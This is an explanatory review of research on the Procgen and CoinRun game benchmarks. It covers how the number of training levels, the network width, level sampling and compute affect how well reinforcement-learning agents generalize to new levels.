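# Procgen and CoinRun: how the number of training levels and network width affect generalization, and whether the results bear on what agents pursue

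## The games, the agents and how they are tested

CoinRun is a simple video game that OpenAI released in 2018 to measure how well a game-playing program handles levels it was not trained on. In December 2019, OpenAI released the Procgen Benchmark, a collection of 16 such games that includes CoinRun. Software generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers have a practically endless supply of levels and can train on some and test on others. OpenAI's researchers found that scores on new levels rise with the number of training levels and with the width of the neural network that plays. These scores don't show whether the network has learned to go for the coin or for something that accompanies the coin in training, which later experiments tested by moving the coin.

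The agents in these games are programs trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts and occasionally receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Before CoinRun, researchers mostly tested such agents on the same levels they had trained on. They usually used the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games in which an agent keeps meeting near-identical situations. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likened this to grading a supervised-learning system, one that learns from labelled examples, on its own training examples. A high score could mean that the agent had learned to play, or that it had memorized a string of button presses that happened to work. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the launch announcement for the larger suite, raises this doubt about the Atari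 games and adds that CoinRun alone was too narrow a test to settle much.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading the old practice can be. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the attempt, roughly as in Atari. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then drew the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Generating levels also avoids the shortage that limited an earlier benchmark, which used separate training and test levels from *Sonic the Hedgehog*. That game has few levels, and agents could not generalize from them.

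### One episode of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Chasms, stationary saws and pacing enemies lie between them, and all are deadly. At every timestep the agent receives a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels, centred on the character, and picks an action (in the Procgen version, one of 15 button combinations). An episode is one attempt at one level, and it ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin or after 1,000 timesteps. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else, so an agent that dies gets nothing, however close it came to the coin.

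An average episode lasts about 100 timesteps, though an optimal player needs between 50 and 500, depending on the level. Each level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which determines the number, length and height of its sections and the density of its obstacles. Easy levels matter early in training because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and can learn nothing until some of those actions reach the coin. For the Procgen paper, researchers hand-picked one very hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, and trained agents on that level alone. After 200 million timesteps, the average reward was still zero in all eight games.

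### Policy, value function and PPO

The policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It takes in the current picture and assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent picks its move at random according to those probabilities. When facing a saw, a trained policy might give "jump right" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among the other actions. Training changes the numerical weights inside the network, which changes the probabilities. The reward is used only during training. Afterward, the policy still chooses actions from pictures but receives no further information about what earns a reward.

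The value function, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, give the standard definition, the expected sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, x the situation, r the reward at each timestep and γ a discount factor just below 1. OpenAI set γ at 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its full reward and a coin 500 steps away for about 61%. In CoinRun the value is therefore close to the chance of reaching the coin times the coin's reward, reduced slightly for delay. The value function provides a standard of comparison during training and does not choose actions. Suppose the coin's reward is 10, and the predicted value is 6 before a difficult jump and 8 after a safe landing. The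 landing brought no reward, but the predicted value rose by about 2, and the jump is credited with that increase. Researchers call this difference between outcome and expectation the advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, uses advantages to improve the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to alternate between playing and updating the policy. In the main Procgen set-up, the agent plays 256 timesteps in each of 256 parallel copies of the game, for a batch of 65,536 moves. PPO estimates the advantage of every move, then goes over the batch three times, making moves that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, while also correcting the value function's predictions. A run of 200 million timesteps repeats this cycle about 3,000 times, with a new batch each time.

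The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how much credit the policy gets for changing in one round. Once the probability of a move has changed by 20% in the favoured direction, PPO's "clipped" objective gives no credit for changing it further. If a jump starts with probability 0.50, for example, raising it above 0.60 earns no more credit until the next batch. PPO limits the change because one batch of play provides little evidence, and a large step based on it can ruin a working policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit, which is worse than random play. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same clipped objective.

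### The two networks

The policy and the value function both use the output of a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. A convolutional layer passes small filters over the picture, covering 3 × 3 cells at a time in the larger network here. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as the edge of a platform, and its responses at all positions form a new grid of numbers called a channel. The input picture has three channels, for red, green and blue. A layer with 16 filters produces 16 channels, and every filter in the next layer takes in all 16. The network's width is the number of channels in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

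The smaller network, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers and is named after the journal *Nature*, which published it in 2015 as part of an Atari-playing agent. Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind built the larger network for IMPALA, a system that spreads training over many machines. OpenAI used the same network but trained it with PPO. It has 15 convolutional layers in three stages. Each stage starts with one convolutional layer, then halves the height and width of the grid, then applies two residual blocks of two convolutional layers each. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its layers only have to learn a correction to the input, which makes deep networks easier to train. After the third stage, another layer reduces the result to 256 numbers. The policy computes its action probabilities from these numbers, and the value function usually computes its prediction from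 them too.

Widening a convolutional layer increases its parameter count faster than its width. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) lists the layers of an IMPALA network at three times the standard width, with 48 channels in the first stage instead of 16. A layer inside that stage's residual blocks has 48 × 48 × 9 = 20,736 filter weights, compared with 2,304 at 16 channels. That is nine times as many, because there are three times as many filters and each takes in three times as many channels. The Procgen paper says that multiplying the channels by k multiplies the parameters by about k². This is right for the convolutional layers, but the layer that outputs the 256 numbers grows only in proportion to k if the 256 stays fixed, and in the 2026 network this layer holds 80% of all parameters.

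### The Procgen suite

The 16 games borrow from familiar arcade types. CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper are platform games. In Maze a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist the player collects coloured keys to open the locks between it and a gem. Chaser resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*, Leaper resembles *Frogger* and Miner resembles *Boulder Dash*. StarPilot, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Plunder and Dodgeball involve shooting or throwing. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish and grows, and in FruitBot it steers a robot through gaps in walls and gathers fruit. All 16 use the same picture size and 15 actions, so the same agent design works for every game.

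The generator varies the artwork and backgrounds in every game, and in most games it also varies the layout and the place or timing of objects. In CoinRun, it varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates, and the types and positions of obstacles, but the coin is always at the same end of the level. Every game has an easy and a hard setting. Each setting covers a range of levels, so the hard setting still includes some easy ones. Training on the easy setting takes about an eighth of the computing needed for the hard one.

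Scores from the 2018 CoinRun cannot be compared directly with scores from the Procgen version. The original game showed the character's speed as two small squares in a corner of the picture. The Procgen version leaves them out, and the standard agent has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it cannot tell from the picture how fast it is moving. *Procgen Benchmark*, the software's documentation, says this change makes the game significantly harder.

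*Procgen Benchmark*, a later edition of the documentation, reports that about 7% of Jumper levels end after one step whatever the agent does, nearly always with no reward. No agent can therefore get a perfect score in Jumper, although the Procgen paper put the share of solvable levels above 99% in every game. OpenAI chose to leave such bugs in place so that new results would stay comparable with published ones.

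### Training levels, held-out levels and scores

To set up an experiment, researchers choose a lowest seed and a number of training levels, N. Each training episode takes place on one of these N levels, picked at random. Held-out levels come from the same generator, but the agent has not trained on them. Their layouts are new, but the rules are the same, and in CoinRun the coin is still at the far right. The Procgen researchers test on the full range of levels, including the training ones, but CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an agent will hardly ever be tested on a level it trained on.

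Testing is zero-shot, meaning the agent plays the held-out levels with its weights frozen. The earlier Sonic benchmark allowed a million timesteps of further training on the test levels. The usual protocols differ mainly in how much training they allow. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the public competition in the last row of the table, which took place at the NeurIPS conference in 2020.

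| Protocol | Training levels | Training timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, original experiments | 100 to 16,000, or unlimited | 256 million |
| Procgen, hard | 500 | 200 million |
| Procgen, easy | 200 | 25 million |
| NeurIPS 2020, generalization track | 200 | 8 million |

The number of timesteps stays the same regardless of the number of training levels, so an agent with fewer levels gets more practice on each. In the original CoinRun experiments, 256 million timesteps amounted to roughly 2 million episodes, or about 4,000 attempts per level with 500 training levels and 125 with 16,000. OpenAI wrote of "thousands to millions" of visits per level, which does not match its own figures. OpenAI averaged the trained agent's results over 10,000 episodes for each point on its graphs, and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

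The generalization gap is the score on training levels minus the score on held-out levels. An agent that collects the coin in 95% of training episodes and 70% of held-out ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in some Procgen games the gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels.

Return is the total reward in an episode, and its scale differs from game to game: the most an agent can earn is 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish. To average across games, researchers convert the mean return R into a normalized return:

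$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_max is the highest return an agent can reach, or in a few games an estimate of it. R_min is the return of an agent trained with the screen blanked out. A normalized return of 0 is therefore no better than blind play, and 1 is close to perfect. In the competition's generalization track, the organizers' PPO agent averaged 0.20 and the winning team's agent averaged 0.61.

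For CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. An agent that collects the coin in 80% of episodes has a mean return of 8, but a normalized return of only 0.6. An R_min of 5 means that an agent with a blank picture and no memory reaches the coin about half the time, even though it can only choose button presses with fixed probabilities.

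## How test scores change with the number of training levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on eight sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, to find out how many levels an agent needs before it can handle new ones. With the unlimited supply, an agent sees a new level in practically every episode, or about 2 million levels in total. The table shows averages over five repeats for agents with the larger network, IMPALA. Scores are the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

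| Training levels (N) | Training score | Held-out score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Training scores here are almost useless for predicting scores on new levels. Agents solve 98 or 99% of the levels they trained on, however many there are. On new levels, an agent trained on 100 levels fails about one attempt in three, and an agent trained on 16,000 fails about one in 45. Most of the improvement comes before 4,000 levels. From 8,000 on, the gap between training and test scores is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it may well be zero. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on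 the network, since agents with the smaller Nature-CNN still had a 12-point gap at 4,000 levels.

Agents trained on more levels also get less practice on each one, so the curve combines the effects of more variety and less repetition. The experiment can't separate the two.

### Mazes and scattered coins

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other games. Because these games require exploration, they added an LSTM to the IMPALA network to carry information from one timestep to the next. In RandomMazes, the agent looks for a goal in a maze 3 to 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it. With 1,000 training levels, agents solved 92% of training mazes and 68% of new ones. At 16,000 levels, the gap was still 12 percentage points, whereas the CoinRun gap had nearly disappeared. The maze gap fell below one point at 64,000 levels and disappeared at 128,000.

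There is no general answer to how many training levels are enough. The gap between training and test scores fell below one point at 8,000 levels in CoinRun, while mazes needed about eight times as many. However, the maze agents also used a different network, so the difference may not be due to the mazes alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the network's LSTM itself generalized poorly, but they did not settle the question.

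In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a larger level, and the agent sometimes has to backtrack to collect them all. Each coin earns a reward of 1, and collecting the last one earns another 9. The agents trained for 2 billion timesteps, with three repeats.

| Training levels (N) | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
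| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows to 1,600, agents score lower on those levels and higher on new ones. Beyond 1,600, both scores rise. The gap between them is practically zero from 25,600 levels on, but the score on new levels still climbs from 12.2 to 15.9, so adding training levels can still help after the gap has closed.

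These agents had not finished learning at 2 billion timesteps. With unlimited levels, training levelled off at a score of about 20, and only after about 6 billion timesteps. The scores at 2 billion timesteps therefore depend partly on how fast the agents learn, and agents trained on more levels seem to learn faster.

### The 16 Procgen games and the fixed sequence

For the Procgen suite, Cobbe and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, 200 million timesteps and four repeats. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also began to rise once the training set passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. This would be unusual in supervised learning, where a system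 usually fits its training examples less well as their number grows.

Curves like these take a lot of computation to produce. One run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so testing a single training-set size in 16 games, with four runs per game, takes roughly 1,500 processor-hours. This is why the standard protocol uses only 500 levels, which Cobbe and colleagues chose because generalization begins to take effect near that size. Its results describe one point near the bottom of the curve, where agents still memorize a great deal.

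In the experiment with a fixed sequence of levels, agents mostly trained on fewer levels than even the smallest of these sets contains, since they rarely got past the 20th level in any game. They also practiced the early levels far more than the later ones. If an agent clears each level 80% of the time, it reaches the 10th level in 13% of episodes and the 20th in 1.4%. In effect, the agents trained on a handful of levels, so it isn't surprising that they did badly when the researchers shuffled the sequence.

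However, the scoring makes the contrast look larger than it would on single levels, because an episode ends at the first failure. An agent that clears 95% of levels gets through 19 in a row on average, while one that clears 67% gets through two. An agent could therefore have learned some general skill and still scored very little on the shuffled levels.

### How a small set permits memorization

Each CoinRun level has a fixed layout and the game is deterministic, so the same actions on the same level produce the same images. An agent without memory can't store a sequence of button presses, but it can do nearly the same thing by learning which action to take for each image it sees repeatedly. With 100 levels and 20,000 attempts at each, it sees the same images constantly.

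Suppose that a stack of crates with a particular shape occurs in 1% of levels, and that in a training set of 100 it appears in one level, just before a chasm. In that level, jumping when the stack appears works every time, and so does jumping at the edge of the chasm. PPO makes a successful jump more likely regardless of which detail prompted it, so the network may come to rely on either detail or on both. On a new level, the same stack may stand in front of a saw, and an agent that relies on the stack will jump into the saw.

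In a set of 16,000 levels, the stack occurs about 160 times, in front of varied terrain. Jumping at it now often fails, so PPO makes the jump less likely in those places. Jumping at the edge of a chasm still works wherever there is one. The network could in principle learn a separate rule for every level by combining enough details, but it would have to fit thousands of these rules into the same weights and learn each from about 125 attempts. The network practices the general rule on every level, so that rule soon becomes easier to learn.

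Adding training levels only removes rules based on details that vary from level to level. The coin is at the far right of every level in these training sets, so "go to the right-hand end" works as well as "go to the coin" however many levels there are. Later researchers therefore built training sets with the coin in other positions.

Cobbe and colleagues also kept the number of CoinRun training levels at 500 and changed how agents trained. Covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours improved held-out scores, as one would expect if agents were relying on incidental details. Making the agent's behaviour more random, either by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by giving it a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied, improved held-out scores more than any standard remedy from supervised learning. A random action pushes the character off its usual path, to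 places for which the agent has no memorized response. However, the agents with more random behaviour trained for 512 million timesteps, twice as long as most of the others. Earlier maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which the CoinRun researchers cite, had also found that similar methods often fail to prevent memorization.

### Level identity inside the network

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, looked for memorization inside the network. They trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game, then trained a linear classifier to identify the level an agent was on from the numbers that its network passes to both the policy and the value function. The classifier picked the right level 49% of the time, against 0.5% for guessing. The generalization gap tended to be larger when these numbers carried more information about the level, with a correlation of 0.6 across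 all games and all the ways of choosing training levels that the researchers tried.

A small grid world illustrates the problem. Blue tiles lead to the goal, and the agent sees only the tiles next to it. If every training level looks different at the start, the agent can recognize the level and walk straight to the goal, ignoring the blue tiles. In one training level, a shortcut makes this faster than following the tiles. The agent then goes the wrong way in a new level that starts out looking like a training level but has its goal elsewhere.

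Garcin and colleagues treat the true state of the game as the current situation plus the parameters of the level, which the agent never observes directly. With few training levels, the agent can infer those parameters from the picture, so it never has to act while unsure which level it is on, but on an unseen level it does. In CoinRun, the picture shows only the character's surroundings. An agent that recognizes the level can leap toward a landing it can't see, because that landing was safe every time before, while an agent on a new level would do better to land where it can see the ground. Garcin and colleagues mention that Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce this reliance on particular levels by training an ensemble of policies instead of a single one.

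There is also a theorem that connects level information to the gap. Garcin and colleagues take it from work by Bertrán and colleagues:

$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{N} \, I(L;\pi)}$$

N is the number of training levels, and D is a constant chosen so that expected returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2. I(L;π) is the mutual information between level and policy, which measures how much one can tell about the level from the agent's action probabilities. If those probabilities are the same function of the situation on every level, and one can't tell the level from them, the gap is zero. Adding levels lowers the limit on the gap because N is in the denominator.

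The limit is loose. If reaching the coin counts as 1, D is 2, and the information can't exceed the natural logarithm of N. The theorem then allows a gap in CoinRun of up to 61 points with 100 levels and 7 points with 16,000, while the measured gaps were 33 and 0.3 points. The theorem gives a reason for the gap to shrink as levels increase, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be at each number of levels.

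Some of the level information in the network probably comes from the value function. Suppose two levels look the same at the start, and the agent reaches the coin 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. With a reward of 10 for the coin, the best prediction from the opening picture alone is about 7, which is wrong by 2 on both levels. The network can remove this error only by using a detail that differs between the levels. The policy usually shares the network, so it can use that detail too. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Procgen agents with separate networks for the policy and the value function. Compared with a shared network, the policy's network held 20% less information about the level, and the value function's held 35% more.

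### Choosing levels instead of adding them

The link between value predictions and level identity helps explain why the choice of levels matters even when their number stays the same. Standard training samples all levels equally often. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that returns more often to levels where the value function's predictions are far off, and reports significantly better generalization in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that, on the easy setting, the method alone significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 games, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images during training.

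Garcin and colleagues argue in *DRED* that the method works because the network has often learned to recognize the levels for which its value predictions are very accurate, and playing those levels less gives the agent less chance to memorize them. Consistent with this, the classifier's accuracy fell from 49% to 35% under prioritized sampling.

They also tried choosing levels directly by how little could be inferred about them from the network. Accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank more than with any other method, but the agents had the worst held-out scores because they had learned less. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the held-out score has risen.

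Garcin and colleagues reproduced the 2020 finding in new experiments on one game, Miner, where prioritized sampling doesn't help. When they enlarged the training set and sampled levels evenly, held-out scores rose and the gap between training and held-out scores shrank. With prioritized sampling, the gap shrank only because training scores dropped. That method had concentrated practice on an unrepresentative part of the training set, and adding levels did not make up for it.

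### The implicit curriculum

Training scores also rise with the number of levels. This needs a separate explanation, because 100,000 levels are harder to memorize than 1,000 and one would expect scores to fall. In both of their papers, Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Levels range from easy to hard, so an agent can learn skills on the easy ones and apply them to the hard ones, without anyone putting the levels in order. The researchers argue that with more levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another.

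Agents trained only on hand-picked hard levels never earned any reward, which fits this explanation because they had nothing easier to start from. But those levels are an extreme case. A random sample of 1,600 levels has almost the same mix of easy and hard ones as a sample of 400,000, so a shortage of easy levels can't have held back the CoinRun-Platforms agents trained on 1,600. If the explanation is right, the difference must lie in how well skills carry over from easy levels to hard ones. An agent that has partly memorized its easy levels has learned little that helps on the hard ones, while an agent trained on a much larger set has to learn more general skills.

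Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, tested whether agents progress from easy to hard levels when all levels are equally likely. They rebuilt Procgen so that researchers can set more than 100 features of a level, such as the number of platforms, and followed PPO agents through 25 million timesteps in nine games. In Ninja, agents mastered levels with few platforms and small gaps before levels with many platforms and wide gaps. The average error that drives learning was largest on levels of medium difficulty, and the largest errors shifted to harder levels as the agent improved. Tan and colleagues define "easy" levels partly as those that agents master early, which makes some of this progression true by definition, but the number of platforms and the width of the gaps are independent measures of difficulty.

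Removing groups of levels from training had mixed results. In CoinRun, leaving out one group stopped the agent from learning, while leaving out another raised the overall score, possibly because that group contained the hardest levels and the agent had been wasting time on them. In several other games, agents played well even on kinds of levels left out of training.

The clearest support comes from Leaper, where the player crosses lanes of traffic and then lanes of water. The original game always has equal numbers of both, from zero to three, so there are only four kinds of level. Agents were slow to move on to the hardest kind, and their learning had still not centred on it after 25 million timesteps. When Tan and colleagues added six intermediate kinds, such as levels with more lanes of one type than the other, learning began to shift toward the hardest kind after about 2 million timesteps.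 Allowing all 16 combinations also sped up learning, but less than adding those six did.

Intermediate levels can thus help agents learn harder ones, and more variety is not always better. But Tan and colleagues always used an unlimited supply of levels and changed only the kinds of levels in it. They leave the link with the number of contexts to future work. A direct test would vary N, keep the mix of difficulties the same, and check whether training scores rise mainly on the hard levels. Until someone does that, the implicit curriculum is a plausible explanation for the rising training scores, but only one part of it has good evidence.

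### Scores against chance

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should compare both training and test scores with those of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. In CoinRun on the easy setting, random play reached the coin in about 33% of episodes. This makes the 67% that the 2018 agents scored after training on 100 levels less impressive than it sounds, although the comparison is rough because the versions of the game differ.

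Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in eight games for 8 million timesteps, a short training run. Each agent was tested both by sampling its actions, as in training, and by always picking the most probable action (greedy play). In CoinRun, the agents reached the coin on 57% of held-out attempts when sampling and 36% when playing greedily, the latter hardly better than chance. In Miner, sampling scored five times as much as random play, and greedy play scored less than random play. Greedy play did better than sampling in FruitBot, so there is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other.

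OpenAI's Procgen code samples actions on both training and held-out levels, so the points on its curves are at least comparable with each other. The code also reports running averages from training, which combine results from several versions of the policy. Keshari did not measure how much difference this makes.

Agents trained on 200 levels of Heist, the game with keys and locks, overfit to those levels. After 8 million timesteps, they did no better than random play on held-out levels. Keshari then trained agents for 25 million timesteps, and their training score rose to 6.9, about twice that of random play, but their held-out score did not change.

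## How test scores change with network width

Cobbe and colleagues also used the Procgen games to test whether larger networks generalize better. They trained agents with the IMPALA network at its standard width, with twice as many channels in every layer, and with four times as many, and compared these with the smaller Nature-CNN. They ran the comparison with 500 training levels per game and again with the full range of levels, each time for 200 million timesteps with three repeats. Nature-CNN hardly learned at all, while wider IMPALA networks scored higher in both versions, though the gains varied by game.

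The number of parameters grew more slowly than the square of the width, because the layer that outputs the 256 numbers grows only in proportion to the width. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports 626,256 parameters at standard width and 1,441,680 at double width, or 2.3 times as many. Counted the same way, the network at four times the width has about 3.65 million, or 5.8 times as many as the standard one. But the convolutional layers do nearly all of the computation, so the widest network needs about 15 times as much computation per picture as the standard one.

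### The learning-rate rule

Cobbe and colleagues changed only the network and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. When they multiplied the number of channels by k, they divided the learning rate by √k, so it fell from 0.0005 at standard width to 0.00025 at four times the width. They also tried other batch sizes and other numbers of passes over each batch, but found no obvious gains.

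The rule accounts for the smaller weights that wider networks start with. A filter adds up inputs from every channel in the layer below. Four times as many channels means four times as many terms, and if the terms are random, their sum becomes about twice as large. The usual initialization compensates by making each weight half as large. OpenAI trained with Adam, an optimizer whose steps depend mostly on the learning rate and very little on the gradient's size. The same step would change the smaller weights by twice as much relative to their size, so the researchers halved the step too.

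Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that the same rule is a good heuristic over a much larger range of widths. But the rule doesn't guarantee that wide and narrow networks learn at the same pace. If the weight changes in an update reinforce each other, four times as many weights moving half as far change the layer's output by twice as much. Trumpp and colleagues print a formula that raises the learning rate with width instead of lowering it. This may be a misprint, but anyone repeating their experiments would have to check.

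### Nature-CNN and IMPALA on CoinRun

OpenAI's earlier comparison of two networks on CoinRun gives little evidence about the effect of width. Nature-CNN's three convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 64 channels, while IMPALA's 15 have 16 or 32 each. IMPALA is therefore narrower, but it is also deeper and has residual blocks, which Nature-CNN lacks. The two have almost the same number of parameters, 600,000 for Nature-CNN and 622,000 for IMPALA, according to Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*.

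The CoinRun researchers also tried IMPALA-Large, which has five residual stages instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. It did better still, but they noticed diminishing returns from even larger networks. Since IMPALA-Large is both deeper and wider, its success can't be credited to width alone. It may also have benefited from having fewer weights in the layer that outputs the 256 numbers, since later research found that shrinking this layer helps by itself. Song and colleagues count 823,000 parameters in IMPALA-Large, which fits a network whose two extra stages each halve the picture's height and width again. The final grid would then be 2 × 2 instead of 8 × 8, and the output layer would have about 66,000 weights instead of 524,000.

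The 2018 results show how architecture and data interact. The table's last two columns split IMPALA's lead on held-out levels into the part due to a higher training score and the part due to a smaller generalization gap. Both parts are calculated from the scores that Cobbe and colleagues published. Scores are percentages, and leads are percentage points.

| Training levels (N) | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA, held-out | IMPALA's lead | From training score | From smaller gap |
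|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA perform equally well. Both solve 99% of the levels they trained on and about two thirds of new ones, presumably because both can rely on memorized details. Going from 100 levels to 4,000 raised IMPALA's score on new levels by 29 points and Nature-CNN's by 12, leaving IMPALA far ahead.

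The source of the lead over Nature-CNN also changes with the number of training levels. At 500 levels, both networks have nearly perfect training scores, so the lead comes almost entirely from a smaller gap between training and test scores. At 16,000 levels, it comes mostly from a higher training score. By then, Nature-CNN no longer overfits much, but it solves only 89% of its training levels.

Architecture can matter when data are scarce, despite the tie at 100 levels. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designs from image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10, while scores on held-out levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Size alone made little difference. Versions of the same residual network with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on held-out levels.

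### Faster learning or a smaller gap

A wider network might do better on new levels because it overfits less, or because it learns more in the same number of timesteps and so plays better on all levels. The Procgen runs on the full range of levels show that the second effect is real, since wider networks scored higher even though agents in those runs couldn't benefit from memorizing levels. Faster learning could therefore explain some or all of the wider networks' advantage on held-out levels in the 500-level runs.

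In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues warned that faster learning on unlimited levels doesn't always go with better generalization, and they recommended testing generalization directly by training on a fixed set of levels. The held-out score from such a test still depends on how much the agent has learned, so it has to be compared with the training score. For the Procgen width experiment, the researchers plotted training and held-out curves for each of the 16 games but gave no figures for the gap between them at each width.

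How a wider network can improve test scores depends on the game. In the original CoinRun, the standard IMPALA network already solved 99% of its 500 training levels. Widening it could raise that score by at most about one percentage point, so any larger gain on new levels would have to come from a smaller gap between training and test scores. In a game where the standard network plays badly even on its training levels, both scores have room to rise. For example, if widening raised the normalized return from 0.3 to 0.7 on training levels and from 0.2 to 0.5 on new levels, the agent would do much better on new levels even though the gap had doubled.

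Other reports of gains from width have the same problem. Mohanty and colleagues include an account from an entrant in the 2020 competition who doubled the channels of the IMPALA network and described changes to the network as the biggest single improvement. Agents in that competition trained for only 8 million timesteps, so anything that sped up learning was especially valuable. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the average gap to a perfect score from 0.58 to 0.36, but they combined wider layers with two other changes: they gave the agent several frames at once and replaced the convolutional layers with three-dimensional ones.

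A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies reports, would be to train networks of different widths to the same score on the same training levels and then compare their scores on held-out levels.

### Width for the same amount of computing

Comparing networks after the same number of timesteps lets the wide ones use much more compute. A narrower network could train for more timesteps with that compute, and it isn't obvious which would score higher.

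Hilton and colleagues studied this trade-off in CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, with networks from about an eighth to nearly three times the standard width. Returns are an awkward measure for the purpose. In StarPilot, for example, it takes some skill to reach a return of 5 or 10 but not much more to reach 15 or 20. The researchers therefore measured an agent by its "intrinsic performance", the least computing with which a network of any size in the same family reaches the same return. This quantity, I, roughly followed a power law:

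$$I^{-\beta} = \left(\frac{P_c}{P}\right)^{\alpha_P} + \left(\frac{E_c}{E}\right)^{\alpha_E}$$

P is the number of parameters, E is the number of timesteps, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to each game. The first term represents the limit set by network size, and the second represents the limit set by the amount of training. Widening the network reduces only the first term, so once that term is small, further widening has almost no effect. For StarPilot on the hard setting, Hilton and colleagues extrapolated to an infinitely wide network and estimated that it would need about half as many timesteps to match the final performance of the largest network they trained.

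In CoinRun, the ratio of failures to successes was inversely proportional to intrinsic performance raised to the power 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. Ten times as much computing, divided well between network size and training, therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of about 2.5 on the easy setting and 3 on the hard one.

The researchers varied depth separately, from 1 to 64 residual blocks per stage, using networks a quarter of the standard width. The same law held, with more noise. The best sizes for deep and wide networks were much closer when measured in calculations per picture than in parameters. For these games, the amount of extra computing may therefore matter more than whether it goes into width or depth. Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on their exact exponents, partly because they took results at different budgets from the same training runs instead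 of tuning each budget separately.

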